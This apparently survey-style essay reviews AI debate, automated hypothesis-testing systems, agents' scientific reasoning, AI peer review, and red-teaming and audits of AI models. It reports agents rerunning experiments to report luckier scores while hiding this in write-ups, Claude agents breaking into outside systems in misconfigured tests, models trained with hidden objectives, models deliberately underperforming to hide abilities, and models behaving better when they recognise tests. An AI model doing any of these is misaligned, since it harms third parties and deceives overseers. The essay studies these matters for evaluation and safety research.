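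| Arcadia Alignment | The whole problem and solution | Stronger model | The solver chose its answer, and the critic had to oppose it |

Differences in what the judges lacked explain why Khan's and Kenton's early results disagreed in 2024, and probably explain much of the difference between human and AI judges in Carro's study. The people in Carro's study had not heard of most of the topics, while the commercial models already knew most of the answers. But when a judge lacks information, the debaters also gain control over what the judge learns. Liu's judges had not read the stories either, and they were right only about half the time.

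A bigger gap in ability between the debaters and the judge does not guarantee a bigger benefit from debate. The smaller Qwen pair in Elasky's study had a wider gap in problem-solving than the larger pair, but debate helped only the larger pair. Gemma was among the weakest judges in Carro's study and lost 25 points. A gap seems to help only if the judge can check what the debaters say. It is still unclear why ordinary people, who were also far behind the debaters, did better than Gemma.

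Assigning sides can make consultancy easier for debate to beat. A judge who always trusted the consultant in Carro's study would be right half of the time. If the consultant could defend the answer it believed, and it answered 70% of questions correctly, the same judge would be right 70% of the time. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing this research, an AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges assessing claims about Covid and climate were also too trusting. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the consultant argued for the wrong side. Elasky's gains are therefore more impressive than similar gains over consultants with assigned answers.

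Experiments that assign debaters a side may also make lying look harder than it would be after training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed. This supports Irving's hypothesis for today's models, but training that rewards winning could teach a model to defend false positions just as well.

Studies disagree about whether rebuttals help, possibly because their critics differed in how free they were to agree with the proposer. Elasky's critic could endorse a right answer, so the proposer often had no false accusation to correct, and rebuttals added nothing. Arcadia's critic had to attack every solution, and rebuttals helped on code and puzzles. Kenton's critic learned to attack almost everything, and rebuttals helped when the judge was too weak to recognize false attacks. This doesn't explain why rebuttals made Arcadia's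 results worse on formal proofs written in Lean.

Kenton's and Gould's results also differ on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton's early tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic, whereas Gould's untrained critic was enough. The likely reason is that Gould's solver could only choose among 50 solutions it had already written. During training, a solver can discover new tricks and reuse them on every problem, and a fixed critic may not expose them. Training a solver on Gould's questions, once against a fixed critic and once against a learning one, would test this explanation.

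## Can AI systems weigh competing scientific hypotheses?

The debates in those experiments were about questions with known answers. Scientists usually can't look up the answer, and a proof checker can't settle a claim about the world, but scientists can run experiments. To weigh rival hypotheses, an AI system has to do roughly what Platt recommended. It must propose the hypotheses, find a test for which they predict different results, run it, and revise its beliefs to fit the result.

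*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, gives agents a list of ways in which a catalyst might turn one chemical into another. In several of them, the catalyst gradually stops working. It may break down by itself, pair up with other catalyst molecules, or react with the starting material or the product. The reaction would slow down in every case, so observing a slowdown can't show which one is happening. A chemist could leave the catalyst alone in solution for an hour before adding anything else. If it has lost activity by then, neither the starting material nor the product can be responsible, because neither was present. Repeating this with twice as much catalyst would distinguish between the other two explanations, since pairing up would then affect a larger share of the molecules.

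*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that keeps a varied set of hypotheses and chooses experiments that discriminate between them. Other methods choose the experiments that most improve their predictions. The system found the right equations and mechanisms more often than earlier methods and needed fewer experiments. But the experiments were all simulations, which leave out much of the noise, cost and failure of a real laboratory.

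The hypotheses a system compares may also all be wrong. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the observed result had a one in 1,000 chance under the first and one in 10,000 under the second. Bayes' rule raises the first to 91%, even though the result was very unlikely under both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that scaling the probabilities to add up to one can hide the need for a new hypothesis, and recommends checking separately how well each hypothesis predicts the data. A system also faces the Duhem-Quine problem of deciding which assumption a failed prediction counts against.

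### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, from 2025, puts most of its effort into proposing and ranking. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several agents then work through a loop, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) sets out in pseudocode:

1. A generation agent proposes hypotheses. One of its methods is to have a language model simulate a debate between experts.
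2. A reflection agent searches the web for evidence about each hypothesis and reviews it critically.
3. A ranking agent enters the hypotheses in a tournament, where they compete in pairs through simulated debates and a model picks the winner.
4. An evolution agent combines hypotheses into new ones, which also enter the tournament.
5. When the hypotheses stop improving, the system sends the scientist a report.

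The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts with the same rating, and the expected chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,200, A should win 76% of the time. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was unexpected. With a common setting that moves at most 32 points per match, A would gain about eight by winning and lose about 24 by losing. The ranking agent prioritizes new hypotheses and pairs with similar ratings, whose matches are the most informative.

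A high Elo rating means only that a hypothesis beat the others, and one will come top even if all of them are false. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that debates, tournaments and AI reviewers all amount to one model grading another. The evolution step adds to the danger because it makes new hypotheses from old ones, and the same kind of judge then grades the results. Even without training, repeated selection can favour whatever the judge overrates.

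According to the survey, laboratory experiments also supported some of the co-scientist's hypotheses, which is rare for systems that generate ideas. These results are much better evidence than a rating, but they don't show that the tournament chose well. Researchers would have to test some low-ranked hypotheses too and see whether they failed more often.

### Betting against "no effect"

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, let a statistical rule decide instead of a judge. Their system, called POPPER, starts from one hypothesis, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to send signals. It then works as follows:

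1. A design agent thinks of a pattern that should be absent from the data if the gene has no such effect. It can see how the data tables are organised but not the data, so it can't pick a test because it knows the result.
2. Another model checks that the pattern really should be absent in that case, and discards the test if not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the pattern is absent.
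4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches 10, the system declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

An e-value is like the payout on a £1 bet against the claim that there is no effect. If there really is no effect, the bet returns £1 or less on average. The numbers in Huang and colleagues' ZAP70 example fit the formula e = 0.5 / √p:

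| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do the genes' activity levels rise and fall together across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect interleukin-2? | None, the test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

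The paper lists no e-value for the failed test, but its final total implies 0.5, as if the test had found nothing. The product of the e-values exceeds 10, so POPPER validates the hypothesis.

Multiplying the e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If there is no effect, a gambler who starts with £1 has £1 or less on average, however many bets they make. The chance of ever reaching £10 is therefore at most one in ten, because a higher chance would put the average above £1 even if the gambler lost everything the rest of the time. This means the system can stop at any point without raising this limit. If it instead ran five independent tests and accepted the hypothesis when any p-value fell below 0.1, it would accept 41% of false hypotheses (1 − 0.9⁵).

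Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on published findings from six fields and on hypotheses about two immune signals. They made false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8 to 10% of the false hypotheses, close to or below the 10% limit, and 58 to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check in step 2, it accepted up to 34% of the false ones. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on one set, so the guarantee fails when the model can't design or run a valid test. Nine specialists did about as well as POPPER and took almost ten times as long, but nine people are too few to detect a modest difference.

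Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own conjectures. POPPER, the method named after him, instead tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, and if it can't, the conjecture is only left unvalidated. "No effect" is also the only rival hypothesis it considers. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both associated mainly with immune cells, so tissues with more of these cells could show more of both even if the gene didn't influence the protein. The second test in the table can't rule this out, and without that test the product would be 5.8 and POPPER would not have validated the hypothesis.

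Anna's first mistake about the roundabout was similar. The data were enough to reject the claim that crashes had not fallen, but they didn't distinguish the roundabout from the factory closure as the cause. Shuffling the data can't measure how often POPPER makes this kind of mistake, because it breaks up misleading correlations along with causal ones. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and found 77% strongly relevant, as step 2 requires, while the automatic check passed 85%.

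### A panel with a challenger

Doctors weigh rival hypotheses whenever they diagnose someone, and Microsoft has built a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, that uses one language model to simulate a panel of doctors. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them. The third is a devil's advocate, who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could refute it. The others monitor costs and check the panel's work.

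*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested a panel played by a language model on simulated cases. The panel had to ask questions and order tests step by step, as a doctor would, and decide when to give a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 model alone was right 78.6% of the time and spent an average of $7,850 per case. With o3 playing the panel, accuracy was 79.9% at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

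*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* also reports that the panel was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. However, the researchers barred the physicians from using outside resources, which doctors normally consult on difficult cases.

These comparisons set the whole panel against a single model or a physician, so they don't show how much the challenger contributed. The panel might do just as well with only a list of diagnoses, a role that chooses the tests, and a role that tracks the budget. Running the same cases without the challenger, while keeping everything else the same, including the amount of computation, would show how much it adds. The business experiments on devil's advocacy give some reason to expect a benefit, but in those experiments people criticised other people's plans, whereas here one model plays every part.

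### Looking for surprises

MAI-DxO starts with a patient and POPPER with a hypothesis. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that starts with only a dataset and has to decide what is worth investigating. It looks for Bayesian surprise, the size of the change in belief that a result causes. If a model gives a hypothesis probability p before the result and q afterwards, the surprise in its simplest form is

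q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

When Ben's evidence lowered Anna's confidence in the roundabout from 0.7 to 0.28, the surprise was 0.54 bits. If it had only raised her confidence to 0.8, the surprise would have been 0.04 bits. AutoDiscovery estimates p and q by repeatedly asking a language model whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. It then tests more hypotheses related to those that produced large surprises, while still trying others. On 21 real datasets, it found a larger number of surprising results than other search methods, and people's judgments of what was surprising agreed well with the model's.

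Unlike an ordinary search for supporting evidence, this rewards a system for finding out that it was wrong. But surprise measures a change in the model's belief, and the new belief may be the mistaken one. Suppose an error in the code reverses a sign, and a model that was 95% sure that smoking causes cancer drops to 5%. The surprise is 3.8 bits, seven times Anna's. Searching many hypotheses makes this worse, because bugs and flukes will be overrepresented among the most surprising results. AutoDiscovery is therefore better seen as a way to choose what to test next, and its results still need something like POPPER's error control. A result may also surprise a language model but be familiar to specialists.

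### What agents do with the evidence

Each of these designs directs a model to test or challenge an idea. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with fewer instructions, running them more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure. Others required it to identify something unknown, such as which metal ions were in a solution, with only a limited amount of the solution to test.

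The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two scaffolds (software that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results). On the hardest versions of the ion task and a molecule identification task, every combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

To see how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues took a sample of traces, the written records of what an agent thought and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled passages in each trace as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and had to quote the words that justified each label. It then drew links between them, for instance where evidence contradicted a hypothesis. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for good and bad patterns of reasoning:

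| Pattern | Share of coded traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathered a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| A refutation led the agent to revise a belief | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In a check of 25 traces, people agreed with the model's labels about 96% of the time and with one another 93% of the time. So the labels seem reliable, although one of the models under study produced them.

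The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent ignored at least one result, and it doesn't measure how much of the evidence each agent ignored. Ignoring a result was also most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where it may do little harm, and least common in the tasks that required hypotheses (60%). The 26% is a share of all coded traces, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing refuted it. It therefore doesn't measure how often an agent revises its belief after a refutation, which would be more useful to know. Even so, an agent that leaves most of its hypotheses untested will encounter few refutations.

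Ríos-García and colleagues then asked what predicted success. A model's reasoning ability, measured on separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical analysis could explain, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. In another experiment, they gave agents the opening steps of a successful run to continue from. This helped with some procedural tasks, but on the harder kinds the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They conclude that better scaffolds can't repair these failures and that developers will have to train models to reason differently.

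The conclusion about scaffolds is too broad, because both scaffolds were general-purpose loops that didn't make the agent test anything. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tried a stricter one. An agent that only planned its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses, without stating a belief and updating it. The agent completed the full cycle when a protocol required it to state a belief for each hypothesis and tie every change to a piece of evidence. Software can therefore produce a record of revision, but the agent chooses the numbers in it and could do so without being much influenced by the evidence. A stronger test would be to change the evidence and see whether the final belief changes with it, as with the objections to Anna's roundabout.

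The models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025), so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's best agents ignore a result.

### The missing "no"

A system can't weigh a hypothesis that it never proposes. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) looked at null hypotheses, which predict no effect or relationship between two things. The study counted only those that researchers expected to be true, not those set up just to be rejected. Human authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and every language model in the study did so much less often. The models were more likely to propose one when the human authors had, but in 90.6% of these cases none of them did.

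The study suggests that models learned this bias from the scientific literature, since journals mostly publish effects that researchers found. People therefore share the bias, but the models exaggerate it. The bias matters because the best alternative to an exciting hypothesis is often that there is no effect. POPPER avoids the problem by including this null hypothesis in every test, though someone still has to suggest the hypothesis it checks.

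Agents may also settle on the wrong explanation for a right answer. *Position* (2026), whose subtitle begins "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism", gave coding agents a program that simulates particles passing a light detector. Each agent had to choose a quantity to measure, and some also explained in physical terms why their choice worked. An answer counted as correct if rerunning the agent's method on its own data reproduced the result it had reported. In some runs, the agent gave a correct answer but defended it with a general claim about the physics that its own data contradicted.

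Checking the answer under the original conditions can't expose a false explanation, because the true one leads to the same answer there. The study's remedy is to test the claim under conditions where the two explanations would lead to different answers. Leaving the catalyst alone for an hour is the same kind of test, but here someone else has to run it, because the agent has already reached its goal.

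### Choosing experiments well and reading them badly

Newer models have become very good at one part of this work, choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks they wrote, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model described experiments in words, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model read the reports and decided what to try next. It could use 40 hours on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

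If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled about every 15 months.

The AI systems' weak point was interpreting results. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores by chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring this variation and later ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and the results that would make it abandon an experiment, much as rivals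 in an adversarial collaboration do. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high, but the comparison covered at most eight tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

TasteVal doesn't require anyone to find out which explanation is true. An agent can raise its score by trying sensible things without learning why they work, so one with the bad habits in the earlier traces could still do well. The score also partly replaces a critic, because the model can use it to see quickly and accurately whether an idea helped. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though this drop could be chance too. None of the 540 submissions they classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component with no precedent in the literature.

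*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, by the research group Epoch AI, of whether a model can carry out a whole project, from the idea to the write-up. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

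Both models knowingly exploited random variation by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the luckier scores. In its private reasoning, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Rerunning helped these models produce a false improvement, although the best human experts used the same procedure to expose one. The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that the mechanisms had little effect.

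Newer models still didn't fully match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but abandoned it after several negative experiments. The method is known to work, so the implementation was probably at fault. Clairaut nearly made the same mistake with Newton's law of gravity. Scientists have to respond to failed predictions, but an agent that drops a good hypothesis after the first few failures is also responding badly to evidence.

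Research also involves judging which projects are worth starting. Anthropic has built a test of this from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, which may be wrong, whereas TasteVal measures how the experiments turned out.

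Epoch AI has also graded models on its own staff's work, from graphic design to planning research, by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That average covers many kinds of work, so it reveals little about how well a model weighs hypotheses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the successors of those two, and found that none met the standard.

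## Can hostile tests and AI reviewers catch what an author misses?

Epoch AI's two agents reran their training experiments and reported the luckier scores, so a useless method could have produced the same improvement. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this problem. Under her severity requirement, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false.

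### Two tests of one claim

Suppose a programmer claims that a program calculates people's ages correctly from any date of birth, but it makes a mistake for people born on 29 February, who are about one in 1,461 of the population. A tester who tries 20 randomly chosen birthdays has a chance of 1 − (1460/1461)²⁰, or about 1.4%, of exposing the mistake. Another tester picks 20 dates that often cause trouble, such as the ends of months and years. If nine in ten such testers would think of 29 February, the chance rises to 90%.

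Both testers do the same amount of work, and the program may pass both tests. But someone who gave this mistake a probability of 50% should still give it almost 50% after the random test, and only 9% after the other one. (Mayo measures severity without prior probabilities, but Bayes' rule favours the same test here.)

The second tester is doing adversarial evaluation, which means testing a system or claim by searching for cases where it fails. How severe the test is depends on the kind of mistake. The same 20 dates might be useless for finding an error that affects only people born before 1900.

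### Experiments meant to break a claim

An agent can easily turn a severe test into a weak one by analysing the same data in many ways and reporting only the best result.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told agent A to produce an analysis showing that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B to produce one showing no link. Both had to make choices that a researcher could defend. Agent A weighted the data to represent the population and adjusted for differences such as income and smoking. Agent B used no weights and adjusted for little more than age and sex.

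Both agents succeeded. Agent A found that an extra 10 units of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27 (p = 0.0006). Agent B found almost no difference (p = 0.855).

The two results conflict less than they appear to. For the same 10 units, agent B's margin of error runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes agent A's estimate. Agent B's analysis was less precise, so it could not detect such a small difference. The researchers also told both agents what to find and suggested ways to find it, so the example shows that agents can do this on request, but not how often they do it unprompted.

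Fa and Culjak argue that running a program quickly exposes many of its faults, whereas reanalysing a survey adds no new measurements and can keep producing plausible stories without ruling any out. They propose a "falsification-first" standard for claims that agents draw from existing data. Each claim should come with the best attempt to disprove it, including checks for other causes, biased samples, measurement errors and arbitrary choices in the analysis. Journals would require a package that reruns the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to disprove the main claim. Scientists used to skip such checks because they took too long, but an agent can test a claim this way almost as easily as it can produce one.

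One objection is that an agent could attack a claim as selectively as it supports one. For example, agent B, if a journal had used it as a hostile reviewer, would have "refuted" agent A by running a cruder analysis. A failed check should count against a claim only if a true claim would probably have passed it. Choosing the checks before anyone sees the results would help, as in an adversarial collaboration.

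Authors' agents may choose tests that are easy to pass or ignore the results, as many did in Ríos-García's experiments. Even a test chosen in good faith may not measure what it was meant to. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes agents that change the method, dataset and settings at once and then credit their own idea with the improvement.

The most serious limitation is that no analysis of this survey can show what causes what. Depressed people may go outdoors less and so make less vitamin D from sunlight. To find out whether vitamin D prevents depression, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a group and compare the two halves. Fa and Culjak accept this limitation. They praise POPPER for trying to falsify claims but point out that it only analyses existing databases. They want agents to design new experiments too, and would treat the agents' findings as hypotheses until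 someone runs those experiments.

### Eight reviewers worth about three

Journals and conferences already use a kind of hostile test, peer review, in which other researchers look for faults in a paper before publication. Reviewers can miss most of these faults. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal read a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none.

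Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different weaknesses, just as adding judges to a debate helps only if they make different mistakes.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had eight language models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They compared the models' reviews with what human reviewers had said and decided at each stage, from the first reviews to the final decision.

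Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3 human reviewers at scoring papers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. The eight also left out 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

The formula for effective voters shows why more models add so little. If the correlation between reviewers' errors were 0.3, eight reviewers would count as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as only 3.3. (The 0.3 is an illustration, and human reviewers are not fully independent either.)

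Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and makers differed. Longino's point that people rarely notice assumptions they share may also apply to models trained on much the same text.

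Having the models read one another's reviews didn't help either. Their scores moved closer together but not closer to the human scores, much like the conforming agents in multi-agent debates. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgements independent again while also improving the panel's scores.

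In another test, nine models played the official who makes the final decision on each paper. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the real officials had read them before deciding.

### What human ratings can stand for

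Human ratings show what informed readers thought of a paper, which helps an editor predict how experts will receive it, but they don't establish whether the paper is right. If every model scored a paper low because of a fatal flaw that the human reviewers had missed, the study would count the low scores as a shared error. Its main measure of missed weaknesses would also give the models no credit for finding the flaw.

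The 33 to 47% also needs to be compared with human performance, since people miss much of what other reviewers notice. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that a GPT model's reviews covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another human's review did. But the GPT model typically raised 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for the humans, and their coverage was about equal after adjusting for length.

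Researchers can test AI reviewers without relying on human opinion by planting errors in papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) plants logical contradictions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also gives the reviewers clean copies, to count how often they object to something that is not wrong. Planted errors give a direct estimate of severity, the chance that a reviewer will catch an error that is there.

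AI reviewers vary widely in what they catch. The system in *Beyond Imitation* detected many contradictions, but authors could still manipulate it. The models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not seen. Instructions probably explain part of the difference. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which models were poor at finding flaws when they reviewed a paper as a whole but did better when told to look for errors.

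Planted errors can't represent everything a reviewer should notice, such as a sound experiment on a pointless question. The biologist Heng Li makes a similar objection in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). He agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks this has little in common with typical reviewing in the life sciences. He also worries about the extra work for authors, who usually have to answer every comment. He once saw an AI produce more than 30 points on a single paper.

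Using more AI reviewers produces more false alarms. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), raising the number of AI reviewers from four to ten increased the average number of comments per paper from 38 to 94 and the number of false alarms from 9 to 29.

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers that well-paid experts had already reviewed for a Harvard service. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors then compared the reviews blind. The AI reviews were rated better on every measure and made incorrect claims roughly one-third as often.

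Li objects that AI judges may favour AI reviews because models reason in similar ways, and that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as a real reviewer would. King and Worthington anticipated the first problem by using a judge from a different company and testing what happened when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. But models from different companies still share errors, so a judge could miss the same faults as the AI reviewer.

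Wei's and King's results are compatible, since one AI review can be better than one human review while seven more AI reviews add little. An editor who already has a good AI review would therefore probably learn more from a human reviewer than from another model.

### Attacking a model, and planting a fault in it

Developers also use hostile tests on AI systems. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system do something its developer wants to prevent, such as revealing private data. (The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.) When an attack works, the developer tries to fix the weakness, and the team attacks again.

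A successful attack proves that the system has a fault, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the system's faults the team was likely to find. Anthropic had this difficulty when it searched records of its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected some security tests to the real internet. An agent's search of about 141,000 records led to three cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems. But the search had missed a group of records. Anthropic noticed them while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth case.

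Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four cases, but no others that were as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the scan worked. But all four came from tests built by the same outside company, so the scan might still miss a case that looked different.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. METR (2026) raised this objection to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in its review of the company's sabotage risk report. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model is well behaved if a badly behaved model would act the same way.

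Blind audits measure how good the testers are. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025:

1. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to please reward models, the automatic scorers used in training, even where the scorers had odd preferences. It learned from invented documents, for example, that they liked chocolate in recipes.
2. Four teams, who didn't know the objective, had three days to investigate the model and explain what was wrong with it.
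3. The researchers compared the teams' explanations with the objective they had planted.

Three teams found the objective. They could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and some found the invented documents by searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. It probably also overstates how well the teams would do at finding a fault that arose by accident, because there would be no documents describing it.

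Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, so the extra agents were useful, unlike Wei's reviewers.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder contest that year. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, as a model might to hide a dangerous ability. Another team could not reliably identify them. Some imitated a weaker model so well that the team could not tell the difference from their answers. More training on the tasks could bring out hidden abilities, but it also improved the models that had not underperformed deliberately, which made them look as if they had. Unlike the Anthropic audit, the contest included such models, so it measured false alarms as well as missed faults.

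### An outsider checks a developer's conclusion

A critic reviewing a company's argument that its models are safe has to judge the argument itself, because nobody has planted faults in it to find. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. In a review published in May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It objected that the argument relied on a small staff survey with vaguely framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence from its own tests and elsewhere supported it.

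Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to July. It argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

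The document includes Claude's review of the argument. Claude may have found mistakes, but its approval would be weak evidence for the conclusion, since a misaligned Claude would also have a reason to approve.

METR published its criticism in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

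This is a severity objection. If Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion about more dangerous models, its conclusion is weak evidence that these are safe. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as the models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But their review relied entirely on that document, so they could not check whether Anthropic had selected or described its evidence fairly. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

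Outside reviewers face other difficulties besides poor access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for an outsider to verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

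METR had much more access for its next review, in November, of the risk from AI that automates AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could not see much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies develop AI faster. METR could only list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss.
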